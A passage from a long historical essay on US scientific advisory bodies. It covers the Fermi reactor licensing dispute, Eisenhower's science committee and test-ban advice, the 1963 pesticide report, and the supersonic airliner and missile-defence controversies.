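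The letter probably influenced the research, since the company filed its new test programme soon after seeing the criticism. But the commission still let the company build before the results were available.

### The unions' lawsuit

On August 31 three unions with many members around Detroit and Toledo asked the commission to suspend the permit and hold a hearing. They were concerned about safety, but they also favoured publicly owned power, it was an election year, and Democrats on the Joint Committee had encouraged them to act. The commission granted the hearing but refused the suspension, so construction continued.

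The unions' lawyer, Benjamin Sigal, relied on the committee and had few other experts to turn to. At the 1957 hearing he asked four members whether they still agreed with their letter. All four said they did, although they added that research had since progressed. No nuclear expert volunteered to testify for the unions. Price had warned the commission's consultants that appearing voluntarily might break conflict-of-interest laws and expose them to prosecution. During the hearing, the commission signed a contract to give the company up to $4.45 million worth of research and other help.

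The commission upheld its own permit in 1958 and again in 1959. In June 1960 an appeals court ruled two to one that the permit was illegal because the law required the same safety finding before construction as before operation. The Supreme Court reversed that ruling seven to two on June 12, 1961. Justice William Brennan wrote for the majority that the commission could wait until the operating licence to make its definitive safety finding, because reactor technology was changing quickly and construction might help solve the problems.

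Justice William Douglas argued in dissent that once a company had spent millions, the momentum would favour the applicant over the public. The majority left it to the commission to judge whether the reactor was safe and how much weight the committee's doubts deserved.

### What Congress changed in 1957

Anderson's staff studied the licensing system, and in March 1957, without waiting for the courts, he introduced a bill to change it. The commission objected that compulsory hearings would cause delay and that publishing the committee's reports would make them less candid.

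He overcame this resistance by attaching his changes to a bill the commission badly wanted. The Price-Anderson bill committed the government to pay for reactor accidents beyond what private insurance would cover. A Brookhaven National Laboratory study for the commission had estimated that the worst accident it considered could kill up to 3,400 people and cause about $7 billion in property damage, although experts thought such an accident very unlikely. General Electric told Congress it would stop work on a large reactor if the bill failed. The commission accepted Anderson's additions, and President Eisenhower signed the act on September 2, 1957.

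| | Before the act | After the act |
|---|---|---|
| Standing | The commission ran the committee as its own advisory body | Congress established the committee by law |
| Review | The commission chose which applications to send | The committee had to review every application for a power or test reactor |
| Reports | Internal | Public |
| Hearings | Usually only if someone asked | On every such application |
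| Effect of an adverse report | Not binding | Not binding |

The last row reflects a deliberate choice. Representative Chet Holifield proposed barring the commission from issuing a licence after an adverse report, which he said would give the committee "some teeth". The House overwhelmingly rejected his amendment. The commission had to obtain the committee's report and make it public, but it could license the reactor even if the report was adverse. A licence application started this procedure, whereas under Europe's AI law a warning from an expert panel can start one.

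The committee soon began working under the new rules. On November 5, 1957, it sent the commission *National Advisory Committee for Aeronautics (NACA)* (Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, 1957), a report on a test reactor near Sandusky, Ohio, that cited the amended law.

It is hard to tell whether publication made the committee less frank. Its later public letters on the Fermi reactor are short and mention no disagreement among members, but the confidential letter of 1956 didn't mention any either. The commission learned how much the members disagreed only because Brooks explained it.

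### The fuel melt of 1966

In October 1962 the committee decided that its doubts had been answered. Its *Report on Enrico Fermi Atomic Power Plant (PRDC)* (1962) credited years of research, including further tests in Idaho and experience with fast reactors in Britain and the Soviet Union. The committee cleared the reactor to run at 1 megawatt of heat, and in November 1964 it approved 200 megawatts.

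The commission was right that researchers could answer the committee's questions during construction, but the committee was also right to doubt the timetable. The committee did not clear even low-power operation until at least two years after the planned start. Other delays may have contributed, but the lawsuit did not halt construction.

On October 5, 1966, some of the reactor's fuel melted after a loose metal plate blocked coolant flow to part of the core. The company installed guards at the coolant inlets to prevent another blockage. In its *Report on Enrico Fermi 1* of December 1969, the committee agreed that the guards made the plant safer and that the plant could restart.

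The accident was different from the ones the committee had described in 1956. The fuel melted because it lost its coolant, not because the chain reaction ran away as it had in Idaho, and the melted fuel did not break through the containment. The accident fits Brooks's separate warning much better, because a loose plate is the kind of trivial detail he had in mind. But it is weak evidence that the commission should have refused the permit. The committee had approved the reactor for 200 megawatts two years before the accident, so its review had also missed the fault. A prototype might not have revealed the fault either, unless it had contained the same part.

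### Influence and criticism after 1957

Some of the committee's published letters show applicants responding to it. *Proposed Nuclear Power Reactor for the City of Piqua, Ohio* (1959) records that the reactor's developers submitted a revised plan after the committee had reported on earlier versions. In *Plutonium Recycle Test Reactor (PRTR)* (1960), the committee found that most of the points in its previous letters were "being satisfactorily settled" and also asked for filters.

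These letters suggest that the committee influenced designs mainly by negotiating before the final decision. Its influence is therefore harder to measure than that of the drug panels, whose votes can be counted. The letters are also the committee's own account, and the commission's staff might have demanded some of the same changes without its involvement.

Critics who thought nuclear oversight was too friendly to industry mostly blamed the regulator. AllGov's *Nuclear Regulatory Commission* describes growing criticism in the 1960s that the Atomic Energy Commission's safety rules were too weak. In 1974 Congress abolished that commission and gave its safety work to the new Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has often faced the same complaint.

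The committee also had industry ties, and one of the three men who first reviewed the Fermi reactor worked for a chemical company. But the committee's refusal to vouch for the reactor in 1956 is hard to reconcile with the idea that industry controlled it. General Electric and the insurers supported Anderson's changes in 1957, and Anderson believed that more open licensing would help the industry grow by winning public confidence. Compulsory review could therefore help companies sell reactors as well as make them safer, provided that people believed the committee could say no.

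President Trump's order of May 23, 2025, *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (White House, 2025), responded to the opposite complaint, that review takes too long. The order states that between 1954 and 1978 the United States authorised 133 civilian reactors that have since been completed. All but a few of those went through the committee's compulsory review, so the review alone cannot explain why construction later slowed so much. It could still add months to an application, which matters more now that the order directs the regulator to set fixed deadlines for its decisions, including one of 18 months for new reactors, according to the White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025).

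### The committee since the 2025 order

The order told the regulator to cut the committee's staff and functions to the legal minimum, and to focus the committee's licensing reviews on issues that are "truly novel or noteworthy". The president could shrink the committee, but only Congress could abolish it. In 2026 its chairman opened a public meeting by explaining that the committee now gave priority to new reactors and safety standards, especially where they raised unusual issues.

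Some members of Congress want to go further with a bill that would limit the committee's reviews. Democrats objected to the bill in July 2026, as Patteson reported in *Dems sound alarm over bill limiting independent reviews of nuclear reactors* (2026). On November 12 the regulator announced a rule that focuses the committee's work on first-of-a-kind designs, emerging safety issues and other matters where its expertise is most useful. The rule will take effect 75 days after publication unless the regulator receives significant objections, according to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026). The committee's current chairman, Greg Halnon, supports the rule.

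The new rule would have sent the Fermi reactor to the committee, because nobody had built a fast breeder like it. Narrowing reviews in this way saves experts' time on familiar designs. But someone must decide in advance which issues deserve attention, and could overlook a dangerous one. The part that caused the 1966 accident would probably not have looked novel or noteworthy.

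## Eisenhower's and Kennedy's science advisers, 1957 to 1963

The hydrogen bomb and reactor committees both worked for the Atomic Energy Commission and had no regular contact with the president. In December 1957 President Eisenhower moved a group of outside scientists into the White House organisation as the President's Science Advisory Committee. Within five months the committee recommended that the United States negotiate an end to nuclear testing. Until then, the government had refused to consider this except as part of a wider disarmament agreement.

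### A committee with direct access

President Truman set up the predecessor of the President's Science Advisory Committee in 1951 in the Office of Defense Mobilization, and its members could reach him only through that office's director. *Eisenhower, scientists, and Sputnik* (Rigden, 2007) reports that Truman never asked for their advice and that they came close to resigning together. Eisenhower made more use of them. After he met them in March 1954, a 42-member study of surprise attack produced the idea for the U-2 spy plane, according to *Experience with the President's Science Advisory Committee* (Garwin, 2012). Garwin, an IBM physicist, later joined the committee.

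The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first artificial satellite, on October 4, 1957, and Eisenhower met the scientists again eleven days later. Their chairman was Isidor Rabi, who had signed the minority annex against the hydrogen bomb in 1949 and had become friends with Eisenhower at Columbia University. Rabi said that many of the president's decisions had a strong scientific component and urged him to appoint a science adviser. James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, suggested a committee to support the adviser. Eisenhower agreed to both proposals and appointed Killian as his adviser on November 7.

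The new committee had 18 members, 11 of them physicists. They kept their jobs at universities and companies and met for two days a month. About a dozen panels of 10 to 15 people did most of the detailed work. Each panel usually included only one or two committee members, and the full committee reviewed the panels' reports. All members had high-level clearances, and some panels on space and intelligence required special ones.

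The President's Science Advisory Committee (1959) listed 37 items from its first 18 months of work, including missile fuels, submarine detection, germ warfare and the technical plans of the Voice of America. The White House published some of the reports, but most of the military ones stayed secret. Some panel members had a stake in the outcome. The panel on solid rocket fuel included senior chemists from companies in that business, and it recommended a vigorous research programme. Garwin says the committee did little to promote government spending on science, because that would have been a conflict of interest. But in 1959 it approved a report recommending a new particle accelerator at Stanford University, and Eisenhower accepted the recommendation.

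The president could dismiss the committee, as Richard Nixon eventually did, and controlled what it published. But other departments could not edit its advice. In March 1959 Killian sent Eisenhower a summary of the technical issues in the test-ban talks and noted that he had not coordinated its views with the State Department, the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission (Killian, in *Memorandum From Killian to Eisenhower*). This arrangement avoided the bureaucratic filter that Primack and von Hippel described. It also reduced outside scrutiny, because congressional committees could not question the science adviser or his immediate staff.

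### What Eisenhower had heard before

Public concern about radioactive fallout grew during the 1950s. Adlai Stevenson, Eisenhower's opponent in the 1956 election, suggested that the United States stop testing nuclear weapons, and by January 1958 more than 9,000 scientists had signed a petition for an international agreement to stop the tests.

Eisenhower's scientific advice came mainly from people connected with the Atomic Energy Commission and the Defense Department. At a meeting that Rigden dates to June 1955, he heard only opposition to a nuclear test ban from Lewis Strauss, the commission's chairman, and the physicists Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence. Teller said that stopping tests would be "a crime against humanity". In June 1957 Teller and Lawrence returned with a colleague, Mark Mills, to describe weapons that would produce little fallout but needed more testing. For *Diplomats,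 Scientists, and Politicians* (1966), the political scientist Harold Jacobson and the lawyer Eric Stein interviewed Eisenhower and most of the American scientists involved in the negotiations. They compare Eisenhower's press conferences before and after the 1957 meeting and find his support for a ban a little more cautious afterwards.

The United States was also cautious because it relied on nuclear weapons to defend Western Europe, and because several officials suspected that the Soviet Union wanted a test ban only as a step towards banning the weapons themselves. On December 15, 1957, Eisenhower wrote to the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, that his government could not accept an end to testing "as an isolated step". The letter shows what American policy was before the new committee had given any advice on it.

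### The advice of spring 1958

On January 6, 1958, the secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, told the National Security Council that nuclear testing was damaging the country's reputation. James Killian, Eisenhower's science adviser, offered to study a ban. A working group under Hans Bethe, a Cornell physicist who had opposed the hydrogen bomb, then examined whether the United States could detect secret tests and how a ban would affect the American and Soviet weapons programmes.

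The group was not obviously biased towards a ban. All 11 members worked on nuclear weapons or on detecting tests, and all but two were military officers or government employees. The exceptions were Bethe and Herbert York, then director of the Livermore weapons laboratory. Bethe recalled that most members were highly sceptical at first. None was a seismologist, although detecting underground tests depended on seismology.

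Accounts of the group's conclusions differ. Jacobson and Stein, writing while the report was still secret, describe a more or less unanimous view that stopping tests in the near future would serve American interests. Bethe (1958), in the letter sent with the report, says only that all the members agreed with it. The declassified text, published by the State Department, shows that the members did not agree on whether a halt would be a net military advantage or disadvantage. The group was therefore unanimous only on the technical questions, and it made no recommendation.

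Bethe presented the report to the National Security Council in early April. Half of its 15 pages dealt with detection, but the council spent about 40 minutes on the military balance and five on detection.

By then the Soviet Union had finished a series of tests and announced that it would stop. Dulles had wanted the United States to announce a halt first, but Strauss and Deputy Defense Secretary Donald Quarles argued that the next American series, Hardtack, would bring important military benefits. Bethe and other members of the science committee agreed with them about the benefits.

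The committee met at an air force base in Puerto Rico from April 8 to 10 and made the overall judgement Bethe's group had avoided. It concluded that a ban would preserve American technical superiority for at least several years, and that this would be impossible if both countries continued testing. It therefore recommended a satisfactory agreement as soon as possible after Hardtack. Rigden reports one dissenting vote.

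This advice was easier for the government to accept than the hydrogen bomb report of 1949, because it justified restraint mainly as a way to stay ahead of the Soviet Union. According to a State Department record, Dulles cited the committee's conclusion in April 1958 when he reviewed the government's position on tests. In another State Department document from that year, officials used the committee's studies to argue that a test halt would freeze weapons development while the United States was ahead.

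### Scientists as negotiators

The next step came mainly from Dulles. In a letter of April 8 to the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, Eisenhower repeated an earlier proposal that technical experts from both sides discuss how to monitor disarmament agreements. Propaganda was one motive. When the draft was discussed, Eisenhower thought that a different proposal, for a conference at the United Nations, might "make Khrushchev squirm", according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*. Dulles thought the Soviets were extremely unlikely to accept the technical talks.

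On April 28 Eisenhower wrote again, this time proposing the talks as preparation for a test suspension. The State Department drafted the letter without consulting the Defense Department or the Atomic Energy Commission. Khrushchev accepted on May 9, but the administration had not agreed on what to do next.

The Conference of Experts opened in Geneva on July 1. Strauss wanted Teller in the Western delegation but met so much resistance that he proposed Lawrence instead. The other two American delegates, James Fisk and Robert Bacher, belonged to the science committee. The Soviet side included a senior diplomat, Semen Tsarapkin, while the State Department sent only junior advisers. Dulles described the Americans' task as "a purely scientific technical job" and expected them to need no political guidance.

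But no monitoring system could catch every small explosion, so someone had to decide how large a secret test the United States could tolerate. The administration had not made this political decision, so the delegates had to settle it in the negotiations.

They also had very little evidence about underground tests, because the United States had carried out only one deep underground explosion, the 1.7-kiloton Rainier test of September 1957. Seismologists hoped to distinguish explosions from earthquakes by the direction the ground first moved. An explosion pushes the ground outwards in every direction, whereas an earthquake usually pulls it inwards in some places. A station in Alaska, about 2,350 miles away, recorded Rainier, but its staff might have missed the signal if they had not known about the test in advance. Investigators knew exactly where the explosion had taken place but still needed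 more than two months to find radioactive material from it.

Despite these gaps, the experts from both sides agreed on a control system that combined monitoring stations with inspections of suspicious sites. They estimated that 20 to 100 earthquakes a year would produce seismic signals indistinguishable from those of explosions of about five kilotons. Their report made it difficult for the United States to avoid negotiations or propose a different system. Diplomats opened treaty talks on October 31, 1958, the day after the last American test of the year, and a testing moratorium of almost three years followed.

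### The new seismic data

The United States had included underground explosions in Hardtack II, its final test series that autumn. Two of them, Logan and Blanca, produced enough data to check the Geneva estimates. Several stations that had recorded Rainier turned out to give unusually high readings. When analysts calculated Rainier's strength, they had left out three other stations that had not recorded it.

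| | Geneva report, August 1958 | American revision, January 1959 |
|---|---|---|
| Seismic magnitude of Rainier | 4.25 | 4.06 |
| Required strength of first movement relative to background noise | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 |
| Earthquakes a year that could be mistaken for a five-kiloton explosion | 20 to 100 | At least 10 times as many |

The change in magnitude was smaller than the 0.4 margin of error, and the scientists who first briefed the diplomats did not think it very significant. But weak earthquakes are much more common than strong ones, so even a small change added many suspicious events. Monitoring a ban would require more stations, more inspections or acceptance that larger explosions could go undetected.

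A second problem came from Teller, who asked scientists at Livermore and the RAND Corporation to look for ways to cheat. Albert Latter, a RAND physicist, calculated that exploding a bomb in a sufficiently large underground cavity could reduce its seismic signal by a factor of several hundred, because the surrounding rock would stay elastic and carry much less of the energy. Bethe had concluded in Geneva that a cavity could not muffle an explosion, but when the science committee heard Latter's theory in January 1959, he and the other members immediately accepted it in general terms.

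The government kept the theory secret until December 1959, partly to avoid teaching the Soviet Union how to cheat. Until then, critics of the treaty had to base their public arguments on the Hardtack II data, although they were more worried about tests hidden in cavities. Supporters had not heard that objection and could not answer it.

### What the mistake cost

According to one account, Eisenhower was furious about the new data. He still insisted on giving them to the public and the Soviet Union, and the committee issued a statement about them on January 5, 1959. Some members later thought the committee had approved the revised figures too hastily. The setback gave opponents of a ban a strong technical argument and made many people feel that scientists had misled them.

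The advisers kept their access despite this. When the chemist George Kistiakowsky replaced Killian in July 1959, Eisenhower told him that the test ban was a priority. The committee also learned from Geneva. *Letter From Killian to Herter* concludes that negotiators needed better technical preparation. The government began a large research programme on detection, called Vela, and gave it more than $51 million in its first two fiscal years.

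But more scientific meetings did not resolve the dispute. Barth's *Science and Politics in Early Nuclear Test Ban Negotiations* (1998) describes a later technical conference where American and Soviet scientists split along national lines over instruments, theories and the handling of data. Relations worsened after the Soviet Union shot down a U-2 in May 1960, and Eisenhower left office without a treaty.

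Jacobson and Stein judge the Geneva report more kindly than its critics did, saying it was probably as good as existing knowledge allowed. They are harder on the advice given in Washington before and during the conference. They think the scientists' hopes for a more orderly world may have kept them from stressing how uncertain their answers were. That criticism seems fair, because the Geneva report extrapolated from a single test.

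Later evidence was mixed. In December 1961 an American explosion in salt, called Gnome, produced a signal several times stronger than Logan's, although both released the energy of five kilotons of TNT. Stations in Sweden, Finland and Japan detected it. But American scientists using the seismic signals alone would have put the explosion 80 miles underground, instead of 1,200 feet, and chosen an inspection area that did not include the site.

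### Kennedy's tests and the limited treaty

The moratorium ended in August 1961, when the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing. It then carried out about 50 explosions in three months, including one of 58 megatons, and overtook the United States in very large weapons. Bethe thought Soviet laboratories had probably worked at full speed throughout the moratorium, while skills and morale at American laboratories had declined somewhat. The committee's prediction that a ban would preserve the American lead had assumed a satisfactory, monitored agreement, which the two countries never reached.

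President Kennedy then had to decide whether to resume tests in the atmosphere. His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, and the State Department opposed the tests, while the Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted them. Kennedy worried about fallout and thought the military benefits would be small, but on March 2, 1962, he announced that tests would go ahead unless the Soviet Union accepted a treaty first.

Wiesner lost even though Kennedy shared much of his assessment. William Foster, director of the government's new arms control agency, persuaded Kennedy that the Soviet Union might gain an important advantage from a second series of tests if the United States had not tested. The opponents won some limits. Kennedy approved only tests that he considered essential and that could not be done underground, and he excluded very large explosions.

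The two governments kept arguing about inspections. The British prime minister, Harold Macmillan, blamed the failure to reach a treaty on "the American 'big hole' obsession", the fear that the Soviet Union would hide tests in underground cavities. A ban that exempted underground tests was easier to monitor from abroad. Senator Albert Gore suggested such a ban in November 1958, but the United States did not seriously propose one until August 1962.

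The treaty that American, British and Soviet representatives initialled in Moscow on July 25, 1963, banned tests in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water but allowed them to continue underground. The seismic data and Latter's theory help explain this exception, but better detection might not have produced a complete ban. The Soviet Union resisted the inspections that Washington wanted, and Jacobson and Stein doubt that the Senate would have approved a comprehensive treaty.

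### Influence or political cover

Rigden argues that scientists may never have had a firmer influence on national policy than under Eisenhower, and that by early 1958 he was listening more to Killian's committee than to Strauss. The dates fit this interpretation. Eisenhower rejected a separate test ban in December 1957, but by the end of April, soon after the committee's advice, he was preparing for one.

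But Eisenhower may already have wanted an agreement. Greene (2006), in *Eisenhower, Science Advice, and the Nuclear Test-Ban Debate, 1945-1963*, concludes that he strongly desired one. Dulles was also pressing for a halt to testing before the committee met in Puerto Rico, because of public opinion rather than physics. On this view, the scientists supplied the technical case that two willing leaders needed against Strauss and the Pentagon.

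The two explanations are compatible. *Captive of a Scientific-Technological Elite* (Greene, 2015) argues that a scientific elite inside the administration had monopolised technical conclusions and inhibited the president. If so, a second group of experts could change policy without changing Eisenhower's goals. The committee probably made it easier for him to separate testing from other disarmament issues in the spring of 1958. It is less likely to have caused the Geneva conference, because he had proposed technical talks before receiving the committee's advice.

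Primack and von Hippel also see rival groups of advisers as a protection against political bias. In *The Uses and Limitations of Science Advisors*, they say the science committee helped Eisenhower and Kennedy resist alarming predictions from experts at the Pentagon and the Atomic Energy Commission. Competition also exposed the committee's mistakes, because Teller had a reason to look for a way to cheat on a test ban that Bethe had missed. Jacobson and Stein therefore recommend that leaders listen to opposing scientists debate each other. Such a debate can settle a factual question even when the answer hurts one side's cause, as it did when Bethe accepted Latter's theory.

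Competing scientific advice can do less to settle disagreements about values than disagreements about facts. By 1962 supporters and opponents of atmospheric testing largely agreed on the science of fallout but disagreed about how much harm was acceptable. The competition was also unequal, because only the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission could run large research programmes on weapons and detection. The Defense Department even ran Vela, the research programme meant to help monitor a test ban.

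### The pesticide report of 1963

The committee's work on pesticides reached the public much faster. In June 1962 the *New Yorker* began serializing Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*. Garwin copied the articles for the other members at their next meeting and pressed for an independent investigation. Wiesner appointed a panel several months later, after Kennedy had expressed concern.

Three of the panel's nine members belonged to the committee, four were university scientists, and the other two were the director of an agricultural research station in Connecticut and a conservationist from the Audubon Society. None came from the Department of Agriculture or a pesticide company, though the panel questioned experts from both. The companies' scientists emphasised the safety of their products and the high cost of developing them. Carson spent nearly a day with the panel, and the members found her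 more moderate than they had expected from the most dramatic parts of her book.

Agriculture officials met with the panel, in what one member called a "long hot session", to discuss a plan to eliminate a beetle in Norfolk, Virginia, by spraying a long-lasting chemical considerably more toxic than DDT. The panel objected strongly, but the department sprayed on schedule. While they were still preparing their report, the advisers could not stop an agency, even though they had access to the president.

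The report criticised attempts to eradicate entire insect species and recommended controlling their numbers instead. It called for tests of pesticides' long-term effects on animals, including cancer and genetic damage, and said the goal should be to eliminate the use of persistent toxic pesticides. Kennedy often asked how the work was going. When he released the report on May 15, 1963, he announced that he had already asked the responsible agencies to carry out its recommendations.

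This is stronger evidence of influence than the test-ban advice. The panel had contradicted the department in charge of pesticides, and the president publicly took the panel's side. But Primack and von Hippel think that without Carson's *Silent Spring*, the government would probably have continued to rely on the National Academy of Sciences' uncritical reports. The White House panel itself said that people had been generally unaware of the toxicity of pesticides until the book appeared.

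## The supersonic airliner, missile defence and the end of the president's committee

Six years after Kennedy released the pesticide report, President Nixon asked for advice on a supersonic airliner. A panel recommended cancelling it, but Nixon kept the panel's report secret and went ahead with the airliner. Congress ended the project in 1971, after some of the government's advisers had argued against it in public. In 1973, Nixon abolished the President's Science Advisory Committee.

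### An aircraft that outgrew its limits

Kennedy committed the government to developing the airliner in June 1963, largely because Britain and France were developing their own, Concorde. An aircraft flying faster than sound trails a shock wave, which people on the ground hear as a loud bang called a sonic boom. It reaches everyone in a strip tens of miles wide beneath the whole supersonic part of the flight.

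Primack and von Hippel tell the project's history in *The Supersonic Transport*, a chapter of *Advice and Dissent*. Kennedy listed three dangers that might justify changing or stopping the work: technical problems that nobody could solve, poor economics, and sonic booms that disturbed the public too much. His proposal measured booms by the extra air pressure they caused, and likened one of 2.5 pounds per square foot to "close range thunder or explosion".

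Boeing won the design competition with wings that changed position in flight, then found the machinery too heavy. The Federal Aviation Administration, which ran the project, chose a much larger aircraft instead of accepting a less economical one or cancelling the project.

| | Kennedy's objective, 1963 | Later Boeing design |
|---|---|---|
| Gross weight | 350,000 pounds | 750,000 pounds |
| Average boom while cruising | Under 1.5 pounds per square foot | 2 |
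| Average boom while accelerating | Under 2 pounds per square foot | 3.5 |
| Engine noise | No more than existing international jets | Far more than any existing jet, measured to the side of the runway |

The government already knew how people reacted to weaker booms. In 1964 the aviation agency exposed Oklahoma City to eight booms a day for five months, at an average of 1.3 pounds per square foot. Afterwards, 73 percent of the residents polled thought they could learn to live with the booms, but more than 15,000 people had complained.

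### Two reviews in 1969

Nixon commissioned two reviews soon after taking office in January 1969. Senior officials carried out one of them, including Russell Train, the undersecretary of the interior, and Lee DuBridge, Nixon's science adviser, who had signed the majority annex against the hydrogen bomb in 1949. Their working panels reported about a month later. One doubted that Concorde would be viable, which weakened the original reason for the American project. Another had "a large element of doubt" that the American aircraft could compete with ordinary jets. The environmental panel concluded that a very high percentage of the people affected would find the sonic booms intolerable, and expected lawsuits over airport noise.

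For the second review, DuBridge's office assembled a panel of outside technical experts under Richard Garwin, the IBM physicist on the president's committee. They worked for about a month and finished a short report on March 30, 1969. It recommended that the government end the development contracts and stop supporting the prototype, whereas the officials' panels had mostly listed problems.

Nixon announced on September 23 that he would continue the supersonic airliner programme, because he wanted the United States to keep its lead in air transport. His one concession was a promise that the aircraft would not fly at supersonic speed over the United States. This answered much of the objection to the sonic boom but made the economics worse, since the aviation agency had based many of its market forecasts on supersonic flights over land.

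### What officials told Congress

The administration tried to keep both reviews confidential. Representative Henry Reuss of Wisconsin forced it to release the officials' documents that autumn, but Congress still approved the year's funding soon afterwards by its usual wide margin.

Garwin's report recommended cancelling the programme, but it stayed secret. On April 3, 1970, DuBridge wrote to Reuss that it would be "unfortunate to leave the impression" that the report was "highly critical" of the programme. Reuss could not check this against the text.

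DuBridge had also reversed his position. In March 1969 he had opposed subsidising an aircraft with "neither commercial attractiveness nor public acceptance". When Senator William Proxmire asked the members of the officials' committee a year later whether they had changed their minds, all the others said their views were substantially the same. DuBridge wrote that Nixon had a broader view of the problem, and that he now shared the president's faith that American industry could solve it. "I am a soldier," he told a congressman. As a full-time member of the administration, DuBridge had a stronger duty than Garwin to support its decisions. That duty could justify defending the aircraft, but not misdescribing a document that Congress could not read.

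In August 1970 William Magruder, the project's director at the Department of Transportation, told a Senate committee that there was no evidence the aircraft was likely to cause significant environmental harm. He attributed this view to "the scientific authorities who have counseled the government". Von Hippel and Primack's article *Public Interest Science* (*Science*, 1972) compared his statement with the environmental panel's findings on booms and airport noise and called it extremely misleading.

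They thought officials misled the public most often by leaving things out. For example, an advisory panel reported in February 1971 that noise suppressors could make the aircraft tolerable near airports. The government published no matching study of how the suppressors would affect the aircraft's performance, although they would have weighed roughly as much as its entire payload.

A badly written report could have a similar effect. In 1968 a National Academy of Sciences panel meant to say that a single boom was unlikely to damage a particular building. The *New York Times* headline was "Sonic Boom Damage Called 'Very Small'". Von Hippel and Primack put the likely damage at around a billion dollars a year if 400 of the aircraft flew supersonically over the country. A rough calculation shows how small individual risks could add up to so much:

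- If each aircraft flew 10,000 supersonic miles a day, with a boom path 50 miles wide over land with 60 people per square mile, people would experience 12 billion booms a day, or about 4.4 trillion a year.
- Earlier tests had led to damage awards of between $222 and $600 per million such exposures, depending on how analysts counted the people within range.
- The total would therefore be between about $1 billion and $2.6 billion a year.

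### Garwin's testimony and the vote in Congress

After DuBridge mentioned the Garwin report in public, several congressional committees invited Garwin, the panel's chairman, to testify, and he accepted. He kept the report confidential and gave his own criticisms of the aircraft, supported by public sources. He explained that he was not a full-time member of the administration and felt "like a lawyer who has many clients", able to work for one as well as another provided he did not use what he had learned in confidence.

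Garwin described how the aviation agency had relaxed the contract each time Boeing missed a target, until it was doubtful whether the aircraft would fit existing airports. His most quoted comparison was that one supersonic airliner would make as much noise at takeoff as 50 jumbo jets. Engineers measure aircraft noise on a logarithmic scale, on which the supersonic aircraft scored 125 and the limit for the new jumbo jets was 108. The 17-unit gap means 10 to the power of 1.7, or about 50, times as much sound energy. The Department of Transportation disputed the comparison without success. However, perceived noisiness doubles only every 10 units on this scale, so the supersonic airliner would have seemed about three times as noisy as one jumbo jet.

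Another critic, William Shurcliff, had less access to the government. He worked at a Harvard and MIT physics laboratory and had co-founded the Citizens League Against the Sonic Boom in 1967. He ran it in his spare time, used only public information, and attracted about 4,000 members. Russell Train, who now chaired the White House Council on Environmental Quality, testified in May 1970 that 500 supersonic airliners might increase the water vapour in part of the stratosphere by 50 to 100 percent and destroy some of the ozone there. Scientists later became more concerned about nitrogen oxides from the engines than about water vapour.

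In 1970 the House approved new funding for the supersonic airliner by 176 votes to 172. The Senate rejected the funding by 52 to 41 that December, and in March 1971 both houses voted to end the project, which had cost nearly $1 billion.

Garwin was one of several causes. Peter Koff, a lawyer who campaigned against the aircraft, thought a 90-minute conversation with Garwin had done most to win the vote of Senator Thomas McIntyre of New Hampshire. *The Supersonic Transport* gives Shurcliff more credit than anyone for keeping supersonic airliners from flying over the country. Primack and von Hippel also conclude that Congress withdrew its support mainly because it had other priorities for the money, and that expert testimony on the weak economics settled the matter. The environment had become a national issue in an election year when the budget was tight. Garwin's report was still secret, so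 its text could not have persuaded anyone in this debate. It mattered because members of Congress knew it existed and wanted to question the man who had led it.

### *Soucie v. David*

Two environmentalists, Gary Soucie of Friends of the Earth and Lloyd Tupling of the Sierra Club, sued for the report under the Freedom of Information Act, which gives the public a right to many federal records. The defendant was Edward David, who had replaced DuBridge as science adviser in September 1970 and also refused to release the report. A district court ruled for the government. It held that the act did not apply to David's Office of Science and Technology, because the office was part of the president's staff, and that executive privilege protected the report.

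An appeals court reversed the ruling on April 13, 1971, weeks after Congress had ended the project. According to Environmental Law Reporter's *Freedom of Information Act exemptions tightly construed* (1971), the judges treated a government body as an agency if it had substantial independent authority to carry out specific functions. David's office advised the president, but it had also taken over the job of evaluating federal science programmes from the National Science Foundation. The judges therefore concluded that it was an agency and that Garwin's evaluation of a federal programme was one of its records.

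The judges told the district court to consider whether any of the act's exemptions applied, rather than ordering the office to hand over the report. One exemption lets agencies withhold internal advice, opinions and recommendations so that officials can exchange ideas freely. It protects facts only if they are "inextricably intertwined" with policymaking. The government might therefore have had to release the panel's factual findings but been allowed to withhold its recommendation to cancel the aircraft.

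David released the report in August 1971, five months after the vote. The case made it harder to withhold technical facts by citing the president's need for advice. But the judges suggested that a body that only advised the president might count as part of his staff, so a president who wanted secrecy could get around the ruling by putting advisers in such a body.

### Safeguard and the use of experts' names

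The same administration was defending an antiballistic missile system, which would use interceptors to destroy incoming nuclear missiles. Confidential advice had helped hold back such systems for a decade. After consulting the president's committee, Eisenhower decided against deployment because the technology was inadequate. Kennedy criticised that decision during the 1960 campaign, but his science advisers soon persuaded him that Eisenhower had been right. This is good evidence that the advisers had influence, because Kennedy had publicly committed himself to the opposite view.

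The advisers lost the argument over missile defence in 1967. President Johnson met the past and present White House science advisers and Pentagon research directors, and all except the serving research director, John Foster, opposed deployment. On September 18, Defense Secretary Robert McNamara announced a light system to defend against China. He said seven of these scientists opposed a larger system against the Soviet Union, but did not mention that all of them except Foster also opposed the light one.

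Garwin and Hans Bethe, who led the test-ban study of 1958, had studied missile defence on the committee's panels since 1957. In March 1968 they argued in *Scientific American* that a system to protect the American population would be futile. Garwin (2022), in *My Seven Decades of Science “Advising”*, described the article as a public summary of the panels' work, based on physics.

Officials could have made publication difficult, since much of the subject was secret. *The Advisor's Dilemma*, another chapter of *Advice and Dissent*, quotes the political scientist Anne Cahn on the Defense Department's review of a talk on which the article was partly based. Bethe recalled spending ten days on the telephone urging the department to approve the talk, and Foster gave up a Saturday golf game to clear it himself. Garwin maintained that he had submitted the talk only for comment and had received guidance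 on what was classified.

On March 14, 1969, Nixon announced Safeguard, which was basically Johnson's system with a new name, new sites away from cities, and more emphasis on protecting American missile bases. The president's committee almost unanimously thought deployment made no sense, but the administration asked members to keep their views confidential. It made an exception for Gordon MacDonald, who was willing to endorse a very limited deployment while researchers developed a better system, so senators heard from the member most favourable to deployment but not from the majority.

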